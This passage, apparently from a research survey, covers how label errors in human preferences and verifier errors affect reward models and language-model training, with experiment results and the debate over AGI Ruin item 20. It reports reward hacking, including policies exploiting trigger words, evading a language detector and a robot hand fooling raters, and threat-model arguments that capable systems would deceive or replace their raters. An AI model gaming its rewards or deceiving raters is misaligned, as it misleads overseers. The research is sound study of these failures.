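These losses are large compared with those of image classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was only one point lower at 35% uniform noise than at 15%. Part of the difference comes from the number of labels. With ten classes, 30% uniform noise reduces the signal strength to 0.67, and a classifier needs about 2.3 times as many examples to compensate. With two labels, the same noise rate reduces it to 0.4, and the classifier needs about 6.3 times as many. By this rule, at 30% noise, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would be worth about 22,000 clean ones, but the comparisons that Luo and colleagues used would be worth only about 3,200.

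Label errors do more harm when the choice between labels is close. Nearly every careful worker would label a clear photograph of a truck correctly, so the correct label starts with a lead of almost 100 percentage points. If careful raters prefer the better of two responses only 60% of the time, its lead is 20 points before any flips, and flipping 30% of the labels reduces it to eight. Evaluation also differs, because an image classifier loses accuracy only when its top prediction changes, while a language model can lose a comparison with another model because its answer is slightly worse.

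### Flips that follow a pattern

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), Bukharin, Hong and colleagues studied what happens when the flips are not random. They trained three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, on the choices of simulated raters who compared short clips of movement. The raters' choices came from a known reward, to which the researchers added one of three kinds of error:

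- Uncertain raters chose the worse clip more often when the two rewards were close.
- Short-sighted raters gave too much weight to the end of a clip.
- Irrational raters reversed their choice in the clearest comparisons.

The table gives each robot's performance as a fraction of what it achieved when trained on the true reward. The figure before each arrow is for ordinary training, and the one after it is for R3M, a method the researchers designed to resist wrong labels.

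| Simulated raters | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, mild | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Uncertain, strong | 0.79 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Short-sighted, strong | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Irrational, mild | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| Irrational, strong | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

For HalfCheetah, the mild irrational raters reversed 6.25% of comparisons, and the formula behind this figure implies that the strong ones reversed 25%. Reversing the clearest quarter destroyed nearly all the benefit of training, because clear comparisons contain most of the information about which behaviour is better. This error pattern resembles GapMax, which places errors far from any boundary and did the most damage in Oyen and colleagues' artificial data.

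The individual figures are uncertain because results varied widely between the ten training runs, especially for Hopper. Performance on Hopper was worse with mildly short-sighted raters (0.16) than with strongly short-sighted ones (0.52).

Xu and colleagues tested errors that depend on the text. They calculated a flip probability for every comparison from features such as response length, using random weights. They flipped every label whose probability exceeded 80%, and adjusted the formula so that this affected a chosen share of the data. This is an extreme kind of feature-dependent noise, because the features completely determine which labels are flipped.

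One of their data sets was HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons in which the two responses usually differ a lot in quality. They trained a model with a billion weights and measured how often it scored the better response higher on clean test comparisons. The third column gives the accuracy to expect if the model repeated every error on new comparisons of the same kinds and was otherwise as accurate as before:

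| Flipped labels | DPO | Expected if the errors recur | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 98.8% |

DPO's accuracy stays close to the third column, so the model seems to have learned most of the errors as if they were correct. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of labels reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, also close to the expected 53.6%. These matches don't prove that the model learned the errors, since flips can also reduce accuracy on correctly labeled comparisons. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, avoided nearly all of the loss.

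A model's accuracy on comparisons is an imperfect guide to the quality of its answers. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the model before preference training was 67% with no labels flipped and 64% with 40% of labels flipped, although its accuracy had dropped almost to chance. On HH_Golden, the win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

### Disagreement among raters

All these flips were artificial. Researchers can study real human errors by having several people judge the same responses. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

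At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. It was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time and differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time. Kappa was low partly because many scores were 7, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

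Some of the disagreement was systematic. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish separated these habits from the quality of the summaries with a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For a summary of quality θ, the log-odds of getting a score of k rather than k − 1 are

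θ − (difficulty of the criterion) − (severity of the rater) − (threshold for k).

The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries, but the new ranking is uncertain because the researchers could not estimate a single model for all the systems and had to fit a separate model for each.

If one rater judges both responses in a comparison, the rater's severity lowers both scores equally and cancels out. Severity matters when developers build comparisons from different raters' scores. Suppose response A is better than B by 0.6 points, but A's rater is one point stricter than B's. B then appears better by 0.4 points, so the comparison is flipped.

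The Rasch model identifies a severe rater by comparing their scores with the other raters' scores, so it can't detect an error that all the raters make. If all fifteen raters gave long summaries an extra point, the model would count that point as part of the summaries' quality.

Agreement rates are also hard to convert into flip rates. Researchers who simulate chat-assistant training often flip 25% of labels, as in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) and in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by Coste and colleagues. Two raters who each made mistakes independently at this rate would agree on 62.5% of comparisons. But two raters who made no mistakes would also agree 62.5% of the time, on average, if 75% of raters preferred the same response in each comparison. Errors that all raters share would not lower agreement.

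### Bias in the labels and bias that training adds

Raters share some errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

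A reward model can also acquire a bias when every label is correct. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of comparisons, and raters always choose the better one. A model that can measure length but not quality matches the most labels by always choosing the longer response. It is then wrong in the other 30% of comparisons, and correcting label errors would not help because there are none.

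A developer can separate the two sources of bias by comparing the reward model's choices with those of its raters and of trusted judges on the same pairs. If the trusted judges choose the longer response in 50% of pairs, the raters in 60% and the model in 75%, ten percentage points of the bias came from the labels and training added another fifteen.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and similar judges on responses rewritten to exaggerate one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. These judges preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) but a positive correlation with a strong reward model's preferences (0.36). The model therefore valued these features more than people did, though it may have learned this from patterns in its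 training data.

### Losses that allow for flips

Most remedies change how strongly each recorded choice affects training. Under ordinary DPO, each recorded choice shifts the score gap in its own favour with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that choice, so the labels with the lowest probability under the model have the strongest effect.

The simplest alternatives assume the same flip rate ε for every comparison. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, which lowers the push to 1 − p − ε. Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, is backward correction for two labels and raises the push to 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε). Xu and colleagues instead build the flip rate into the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did, but let it vary between comparisons. This multiplies the ordinary push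 by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

R3M adds an adjustable term δ to the score gap of each comparison and charges a penalty of λ|δ| for using it. The best value of δ has a simple formula, which Bukharin and colleagues derive:

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (score gap in favour of the recorded choice), 0).

If the model disagrees with a label, δ makes up the difference so that the scores don't have to. The effect is to limit the push to λ. These are the strengths for a flip rate of 20% and, as an example, λ = 0.3:

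| Probability of the recorded choice, p | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robust DPO gives a flipped label even more influence than ordinary DPO does, and relies on correct labels to cancel the flips. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model assigns a 98% probability to the better response being preferred. The correct labels then contribute 0.8 × 0.35 to the update, and the flipped labels contribute 0.2 × 1.31 in the opposite direction. Before rounding, the difference is 0.02, which is what clean labels would give. As with class labels, the correction increases variance.

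In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, rDPO recovered only part of the loss from random flips, although the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Its win rates were 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, with win rates of 43.9%, 36.6% and 29.9%.

Methods that treat each comparison separately did better. Luo and colleagues' method, which reduces or reverses the weight of labels that strongly contradict the model, won between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. So did PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which uses the score gap to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie.

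There is only weak evidence that these methods found the flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections almost evenly over all comparisons, so when 20% of labels were flipped, 20% of its total correction fell on them, as would happen by chance. The share was 43% for Luo and colleagues' method, but the two methods had nearly the same win rate. Both also did better than ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, with win rates of 52.8% and 53.8%. Some of the benefit may come from correcting for errors already in UltraFeedback. More of it probably comes from limiting how much any single label can affect the model, which would also reduce overfitting.

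Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on human comparisons without added flips, using a language model with seven billion weights. Another language model judged the answers against those the model gave before preference training. The win rate with R3M was 64.1% for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% with DPO. A simpler method did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but it doubled the computation because it trained once, removed comparisons with small score gaps and trained again. R3M also beat DPO when they flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

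R3M used its extra term for only 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. The dialogue comparisons came from HH-RLHF, where Pan and colleagues estimated 39% noise with confident learning. The R3M percentages depend on the penalty λ, which Bukharin and colleagues chose by tuning, so they, like the 39% estimate, do not reliably measure how many labels are wrong.

The guarantee for R3M also requires the fraction of wrong labels to shrink as the data grow. With s wrong labels among n comparisons, the bound on the squared error in the scores includes a term proportional to s/n. If raters keep making mistakes at the same rate, this term stays constant however many comparisons they provide.

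### Filtering labels by similarity

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar examples. It pairs recorded labels with the model's predictions using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is small when a label and a prediction agree and their responses have similar features. The method has to match only a chosen share of the examples, so it leaves out those with the largest mismatch. The share that worked best was close to the fraction of correct labels, which a developer would have to estimate.

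The researchers tested SelectiveRM on labels for single responses rather than on comparisons. They divided the ratings in three collections into high and low, flipped some of the training labels, and measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each method could explain:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
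| Forward correction | 11.6% | 40.9% | 66.8% |
| Best earlier method | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| SelectiveRM | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

SelectiveRM performed much better than training without correction, but only slightly better than the best earlier method. The test conditions were also favourable, because its features came from an existing reward model that the flipped labels could not affect. Features that already reflect quality make it easier to find similar responses with conflicting labels.

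### When most raters share an error

Luo and colleagues compared several remedies in their simulation with skewed features, where ordinary training had an average angle error of 34°. The error was between 32° and 34° with rDPO, PLC-DPO, a version of the R3M penalty, two older statistical methods and their own method. Some remedies brought the scale of the weights closer to the truth, but none did much to correct their direction.

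The remedies differ in the errors on which researchers have tested them and in what they need to correct a shared error:

| Remedy | Flips in the tests | Can it correct an error that most raters share? |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Random, and determined by text features | No, because it assumes one flip rate for all comparisons |
| R3M | Random, and simulated uncertain, short-sighted and irrational raters | Only if the rest of the data contradicts the error |
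| FA-DPO | Determined by text features | Yes, if its features identify the affected comparisons and the rest of the data contradicts the error |
| Weights of Luo and colleagues | Random, confined to clear cases, and linked to an irrelevant feature | Only if the first fit already points in roughly the right direction |
| SelectiveRM | Added to labels for single responses | Not if similar responses have the same error |

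The results for R3M with short-sighted raters show that limiting each label's influence does little when the bias runs through the whole data set. These simulated raters all made the same mistake, and R3M improved performance by between 0.02 and 0.10 in the strong version. If 60% of raters choose the worse response and every label has equal influence, the reward model still learns to prefer the worse response.

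FA-DPO succeeded on HH_Golden even though every label was wrong for some kinds of comparison. Most comparisons were labelled correctly, so the model could learn from them what a good response looks like. FA-DPO could then detect that the labels on comparisons with certain lengths contradicted this, and reverse them. The order of these steps matters. With 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% when Xu and colleagues trained the flip estimates first, using what the language model had learned early on, and 77% to 85% when they omitted this step.

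The test also suited the method, because the flips depended partly on the features that FA-DPO used to find them. Those features do not show which response is longer. If raters favour long responses throughout the data, the language model learns this preference, and there are no correct comparisons that FA-DPO could use to detect the mistake.

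## Training a policy on rewards with random or systematic errors

Developers use a reward model to train a policy, which is a language model that writes responses to prompts. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. This changes the mix of responses that the reward model scores, so an error that affects one response in a thousand at the start of training can affect most of them by the end.

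The closest controlled comparisons of random and systematic errors use a verifier instead of a reward model. A verifier automatically compares a response with a known answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set misleads

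Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If there are no false negatives, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training raises the average reward, which equals p and does not depend on q. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the average reward goes up by 30 percentage points, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 40%.

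Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that in an idealised, smooth version of training, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss of correct responses as errors make up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from the verifier accepting more responses. Moya and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which wrong responses contribute more to the gradient as their share of accepted responses grows. This tends to increase their share further, although other effects can outweigh it. The record of prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so detecting the problem requires outside information, as with the blurred trucks.

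A test set made in advance cannot show how q will change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed collection of responses, whereas training applies the reward model only to responses from the current policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it.

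A more accurate verifier can produce a worse policy. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked mathematical answers with rules and had a small language model re-examine the ones the rules rejected. Fine-tuning that language model raised the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. But the policy's best average score on six mathematics tests was 55.6% when trained with the fine-tuned version and 57.3% with the original. The policy had found patterns that the fine-tuned version wrongly accepted.

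*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how such errors grow. A policy was trained on medical questions, with a weaker language model judging each response against a checklist. On responses from the untrained policy, a panel of stronger models classified about 10% of the judge's verdicts as false positives. Of the checklist items that the judge newly credited during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early on and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Training made the errors more common, but the kinds of error hardly changed.

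### Random errors leave nothing to exploit

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, whatever else the response contains. The average reward is then ρ₀ for a wrong response and 1 − ρ₁ for a correct one, and the difference is

J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

J is the same quantity as the determinant 1 − a − b for two classes. All wrong responses are equally likely to be rewarded, so if J is positive, the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, errors slow learning but do not change where it ends if J is positive. In the same model, the policy learns nothing if J is zero and learns to give wrong answers if J is negative. The paper also reports the same boundary at J = 0 for a language model trained to write Python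 programs.

### Random and systematic errors on the same task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With this task, they could always compute the correct verdict before introducing errors. Each model trained for 500 steps, answering 64 new questions four times each at every step.

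For random errors, they flipped the verdict on wrong or on correct answers with a fixed probability. For systematic errors, they flipped it whenever the response had a certain property, the trigger. The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new questions correctly:

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
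| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
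| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time under the same sampling settings.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

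Systematic false positives were much worse. The training method compares the four responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all four get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stalled.

The two trigger words led to different results because they were associated with different ways of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling Python code and then made up its output.

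Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain a trigger and calculate how much better or worse than average a perfect verifier would rate them. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
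|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases were about equally bad signs. The rarer one disappeared as the model learned to add, but the more common one took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

An error that ruins one policy can therefore be harmless to another. When Egashira and colleagues trained a different Qwen model that was already tuned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" and learned as if the verifier were perfect.

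The initial error rate also doesn't predict the outcome. The policy collapsed completely under a verifier whose false-positive rate was very low at first, which puts J close to 1. The verifier that rejected English began with J close to 0 and only delayed learning. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy did worse, probably because the errors now pushed it to over- or underestimate.

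Making a systematic error partly random reduced the damage. When wrong answers containing "python" were rewarded only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to normal. In both cases, correct answers still earned a higher average reward than wrong answers containing "python", which may be why the policy kept improving.

Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step also helped, removing most of the damage from the errors that had caused plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step, and in most of these runs the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

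The broad pattern held for three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion weights. However, the evidence comes from a single arithmetic task, with triggers that the researchers chose.

### What random errors cost, and how far correction goes

Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random errors delay training but have little effect on the final result. This fits Qwen's results, but OLMo lost more than 13 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

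In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A policy that learns more slowly improves less in 500 steps. Random errors also multiply the differences in reward by the factor J but leave the penalty unchanged. At J = 0.5, the penalty has roughly twice as much relative weight, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and longer training alone may not close the gap. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

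Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried to recover the performance lost to verifier errors with the backward correction used for class labels. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted response and (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. They also tested a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. On mathematics problems with these error rates, policies trained with either correction performed close to those trained on correct rewards.

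The benefit is a little surprising, because the uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction on average, with 0.7 times the strength. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The usual training method rescales the rewards within each group of responses, which would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues leave out that step.

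They also tested errors that depended partly on the answer's format. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Training without correction lowered a small model's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. Backward correction raised it to 31.2% and forward correction to 31.9%.

This test did not include a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger, and both corrections would probably fail against one. The corrected reward depends only on the verdict, so an accepted "python" response still earns as much as a correct answer. Cai and colleagues show that bias remains whenever the verifier's errors are related to features that also affect how the policy writes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against errors of this kind.

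Some systematic false positives do not spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak software tests that accept some faulty programs, and found that the share of reward going to these programs did not grow, even in runs twice as long as first planned. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The agreement among their 58 studies is less independent than it may appear, because Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

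### From verifiers to reward models

A verifier with random errors may reject an answer once and accept it the next time, whereas a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. If a reward model is trained on too few comparisons for randomly flipped labels to average out, the flips leave fixed errors in its scores, and a policy could learn to exploit these like any other systematic error. The mild effects found for random verifier errors therefore do not show that a policy is safe from random flips in a small set of comparisons.

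The results for systematic errors are closer to the case of reward models, but a verifier's reward has a maximum, and the arithmetic policies stopped improving once nearly every response earned it. A learned score has no maximum in the Bradley–Terry model. If the score rises with length, one response in a group will nearly always be longer than the others and score higher, so the policy could keep lengthening its responses after a verifier's reward would have levelled off.

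Arithmetic also has a correct answer that researchers can compute at every step, so Egashira and colleagues could tell a plateau from a collapse and supply correct verdicts during training. For advice or a summary, the nearest equivalent is the judgement of other people or stronger models, and they may make the same error.

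## The dispute over systematic errors by human raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI systems much more capable than people to kill everyone unless researchers first solve several technical problems. He set out his reasons in a long numbered list in 2022, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Item 20 is about human feedback, and people on both sides of the argument have cited label-noise experiments in discussing it. It has four steps:

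1. Human raters make errors that are regular, easy to describe and predictable.
2. The best prediction of raters' scores therefore includes their errors, and gives high scores to cases that mislead raters.
3. A system that learns faithfully from the scores learns this prediction, which differs from what people want.
4. If a system learns the prediction perfectly and then does whatever earns the highest score, it kills the people who give the scores.

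The second and third steps closely resemble the argument about the ideal learner, which learns the noisy posterior even though its developers want the clean one. Yudkowsky calls the second step a fact about the environment rather than about the learning system, so a better training method would not change it.

The last step needs more than a rater who overvalues length, since a system that maximised that rater's scores would only write very long answers. According to item 18 of MIRI's list, a sufficiently capable system can also raise its score by deceiving its raters, or by replacing them with something that gives higher scores. Item 21 is that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct a wrong goal that fits all the ratings. The blurred trucks raised the same difficulty, because two different situations produced identical labels.

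Item 20 describes a system that learns and maximises perfectly. In real training, both learning and maximisation are imperfect, and much of the dispute is about how far the conclusion still holds.

### A small loss of accuracy or a disaster

In the fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Zack M. Davis questioned the argument. Its character Doomimir holds views close to Yudkowsky's, while Simplicia is more hopeful about current methods. Simplicia finds it plausible that errors in human ratings would favour gaming the training process. But she doesn't know how to reconcile this with the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, in which networks learned to read digits from twenty noisy labels for every clean one. If future systems are similar, she asks, why wouldn't biased ratings cause a small loss of performance instead of death?

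She doesn't claim that the experiment settles the matter. The digits may be too unlike advanced AI, and the thought experiment may also make assumptions that don't hold for advanced AI. She worries more broadly that arguments of this kind have a poor record. For example, networks trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic learn a method that also works for the others. Yet one might expect deep networks always to overfit, because far more functions fit a training set and generalise badly than fit it and generalise well.

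In the original version, Simplicia spoke of twenty wrong labels for every correct one, a figure Davis later corrected. That ratio would be a noise rate of about 95%, past the 90% tipping point for ten digits.

The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers the question, but readers continued the argument in the comments.

### Errors that are regular but in the minority

A critic of item 20 pointed out that the networks had performed well even when label errors were biased towards easily confused digits. A defender replied that the correct label had always been at least as frequent as any wrong one, and that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% once the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one. Item 20 is about cases in which most raters choose the wrong answer, and the experiment suggests that a network would learn that answer in those cases. The defender added that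 the experiment was not very relevant either way.

The critic was not persuaded, arguing that people decide what a network's outputs stand for. If most of the training labels for the digit 1 are "7", a network that answers "7" is only doing what it was trained to do. The critic also argued that an error affecting a large minority of the labels is regular and easy to describe too. If such errors were harmful, accuracy should have fallen noticeably as they became more common, but it hardly did.

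This last argument depends on what "regular" means. "A fifth of the 1s are labelled 7" is a short description of the noise, but it doesn't help predict which 1s are mislabelled. Another commenter explained the difference with two decks of cards, in an example slightly simplified here. Every card in deck A shows 0 and every card in deck B shows 1. If someone swaps a third of the cards between the decks at random, the best guess for deck A is still 0, which is right for every card of the original deck. If they swap every third card instead, the error rate is the same, but a learner that knows each card's position can learn the pattern and will then give the wrong answer for a third of the original deck.

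Yudkowsky's word "predictable" fits the second way of swapping, but the errors in the digit experiment are like the first, so the high accuracy with minority errors is weak evidence against item 20. Oyen and colleagues tested the effect of majority errors, which the defender could only infer, and their networks did adopt the wrong labels once these outnumbered the correct ones.

### Top predictions and probabilities

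The defender also explained why minority errors do so little damage to accuracy. As with the ideal learner, accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it should stay high until the wrong label is as common as the correct one. If the network instead sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities, accuracy would decline steadily as noise increased. For example, if a fifth of the 1s in the training set were labelled "7", the network would call a fifth of the 1s "7".

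The critic thought this prediction was reasonable but said it didn't match the published graphs. Under uniform noise, the correct label was the most frequent at every noise level, so the prediction implied that accuracy would stay flat, but it fell. Another reader suggested that the networks had too little data to learn the correct labels despite the noise. That seems right, because the decline disappeared when Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch. The defender's account therefore describes a network with plenty of data.

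However, errors by a minority of raters can change which response a reward model scores higher, as in the earlier example of quality and length. The critic's inference from digits to human ratings therefore fails, and so does the defender's suggestion that only errors made by most raters matter much.

### Predicting the rater or judging the response

Davis discussed another part of the question in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, using Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization". Christiano describes two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would choose, while the other connects videos with descriptions roughly as a human brain does. The two give the same labels to ordinary videos. But if a video shows only a written offer of $100 for labelling it "apple", the first may label it "apple", because some people would accept the offer.

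Davis agrees that a search through all possible programs for the one that earns the most reward would find something like the first system. He doubts that this tells us much about a network trained on a large body of text and then given limited further training. He thinks it is a complicated empirical question which kind of system results.

A commenter called johnswentworth wrote further lines for Doomimir, who argues in them that a system need not be extremely powerful to predict raters' mistakes. People easily understand that a bribe might work, so a capable network should too, and networks can learn smaller mistakes one at a time. In a 2017 example, human raters judged a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping.

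Simplicia answers that the robot had learned everything it knew from the ratings. A language model learns most of its abilities from text, and developers then penalise it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after the further training, and the sum runs over all responses. This is less protective than it sounds, as another comment points out. The penalty is large for responses that the original model would almost never give, but it doesn't depend on whether a response is harmful. If the original model makes a certain kind of false promise in one response out of a thousand, a policy can make it every time for a penalty of only log 1000, or about 6.9.

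Simplicia's best evidence for the penalty comes from Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained language models to summarise texts. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores rose, but people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell. Doomimir replies that people also judged the final summaries, so the study could show where the reward model differed from human raters, but not where the raters themselves were wrong. If everyone believes the same falsehood, or nobody has time to check an answer's citations, an evaluation by similar raters will not reveal the resulting errors.

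To measure such errors, researchers need a better judge than the one who supplied the training labels. Such a judge is hard to find for human raters, but researchers can imitate the situation by using a weak language model to label the data.

### A weak supervisor for a strong model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their experiments had three parts:

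1. They trained a small language model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. This model is the supervisor.
2. They trained a larger language model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out what it could achieve without the errors.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

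(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 66%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 6 of 20 points, or 30% of the gap. A student that only imitates its supervisor would also be right 60% of the time and recover none of the gap.

The supervisor's mistakes are structured because a small model fails more often on some questions than on others. The results varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, students with ordinary training usually recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When the students were reward models trained on comparisons between ChatGPT responses, they usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than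 20%.

Burns and colleagues then added a loss term that encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

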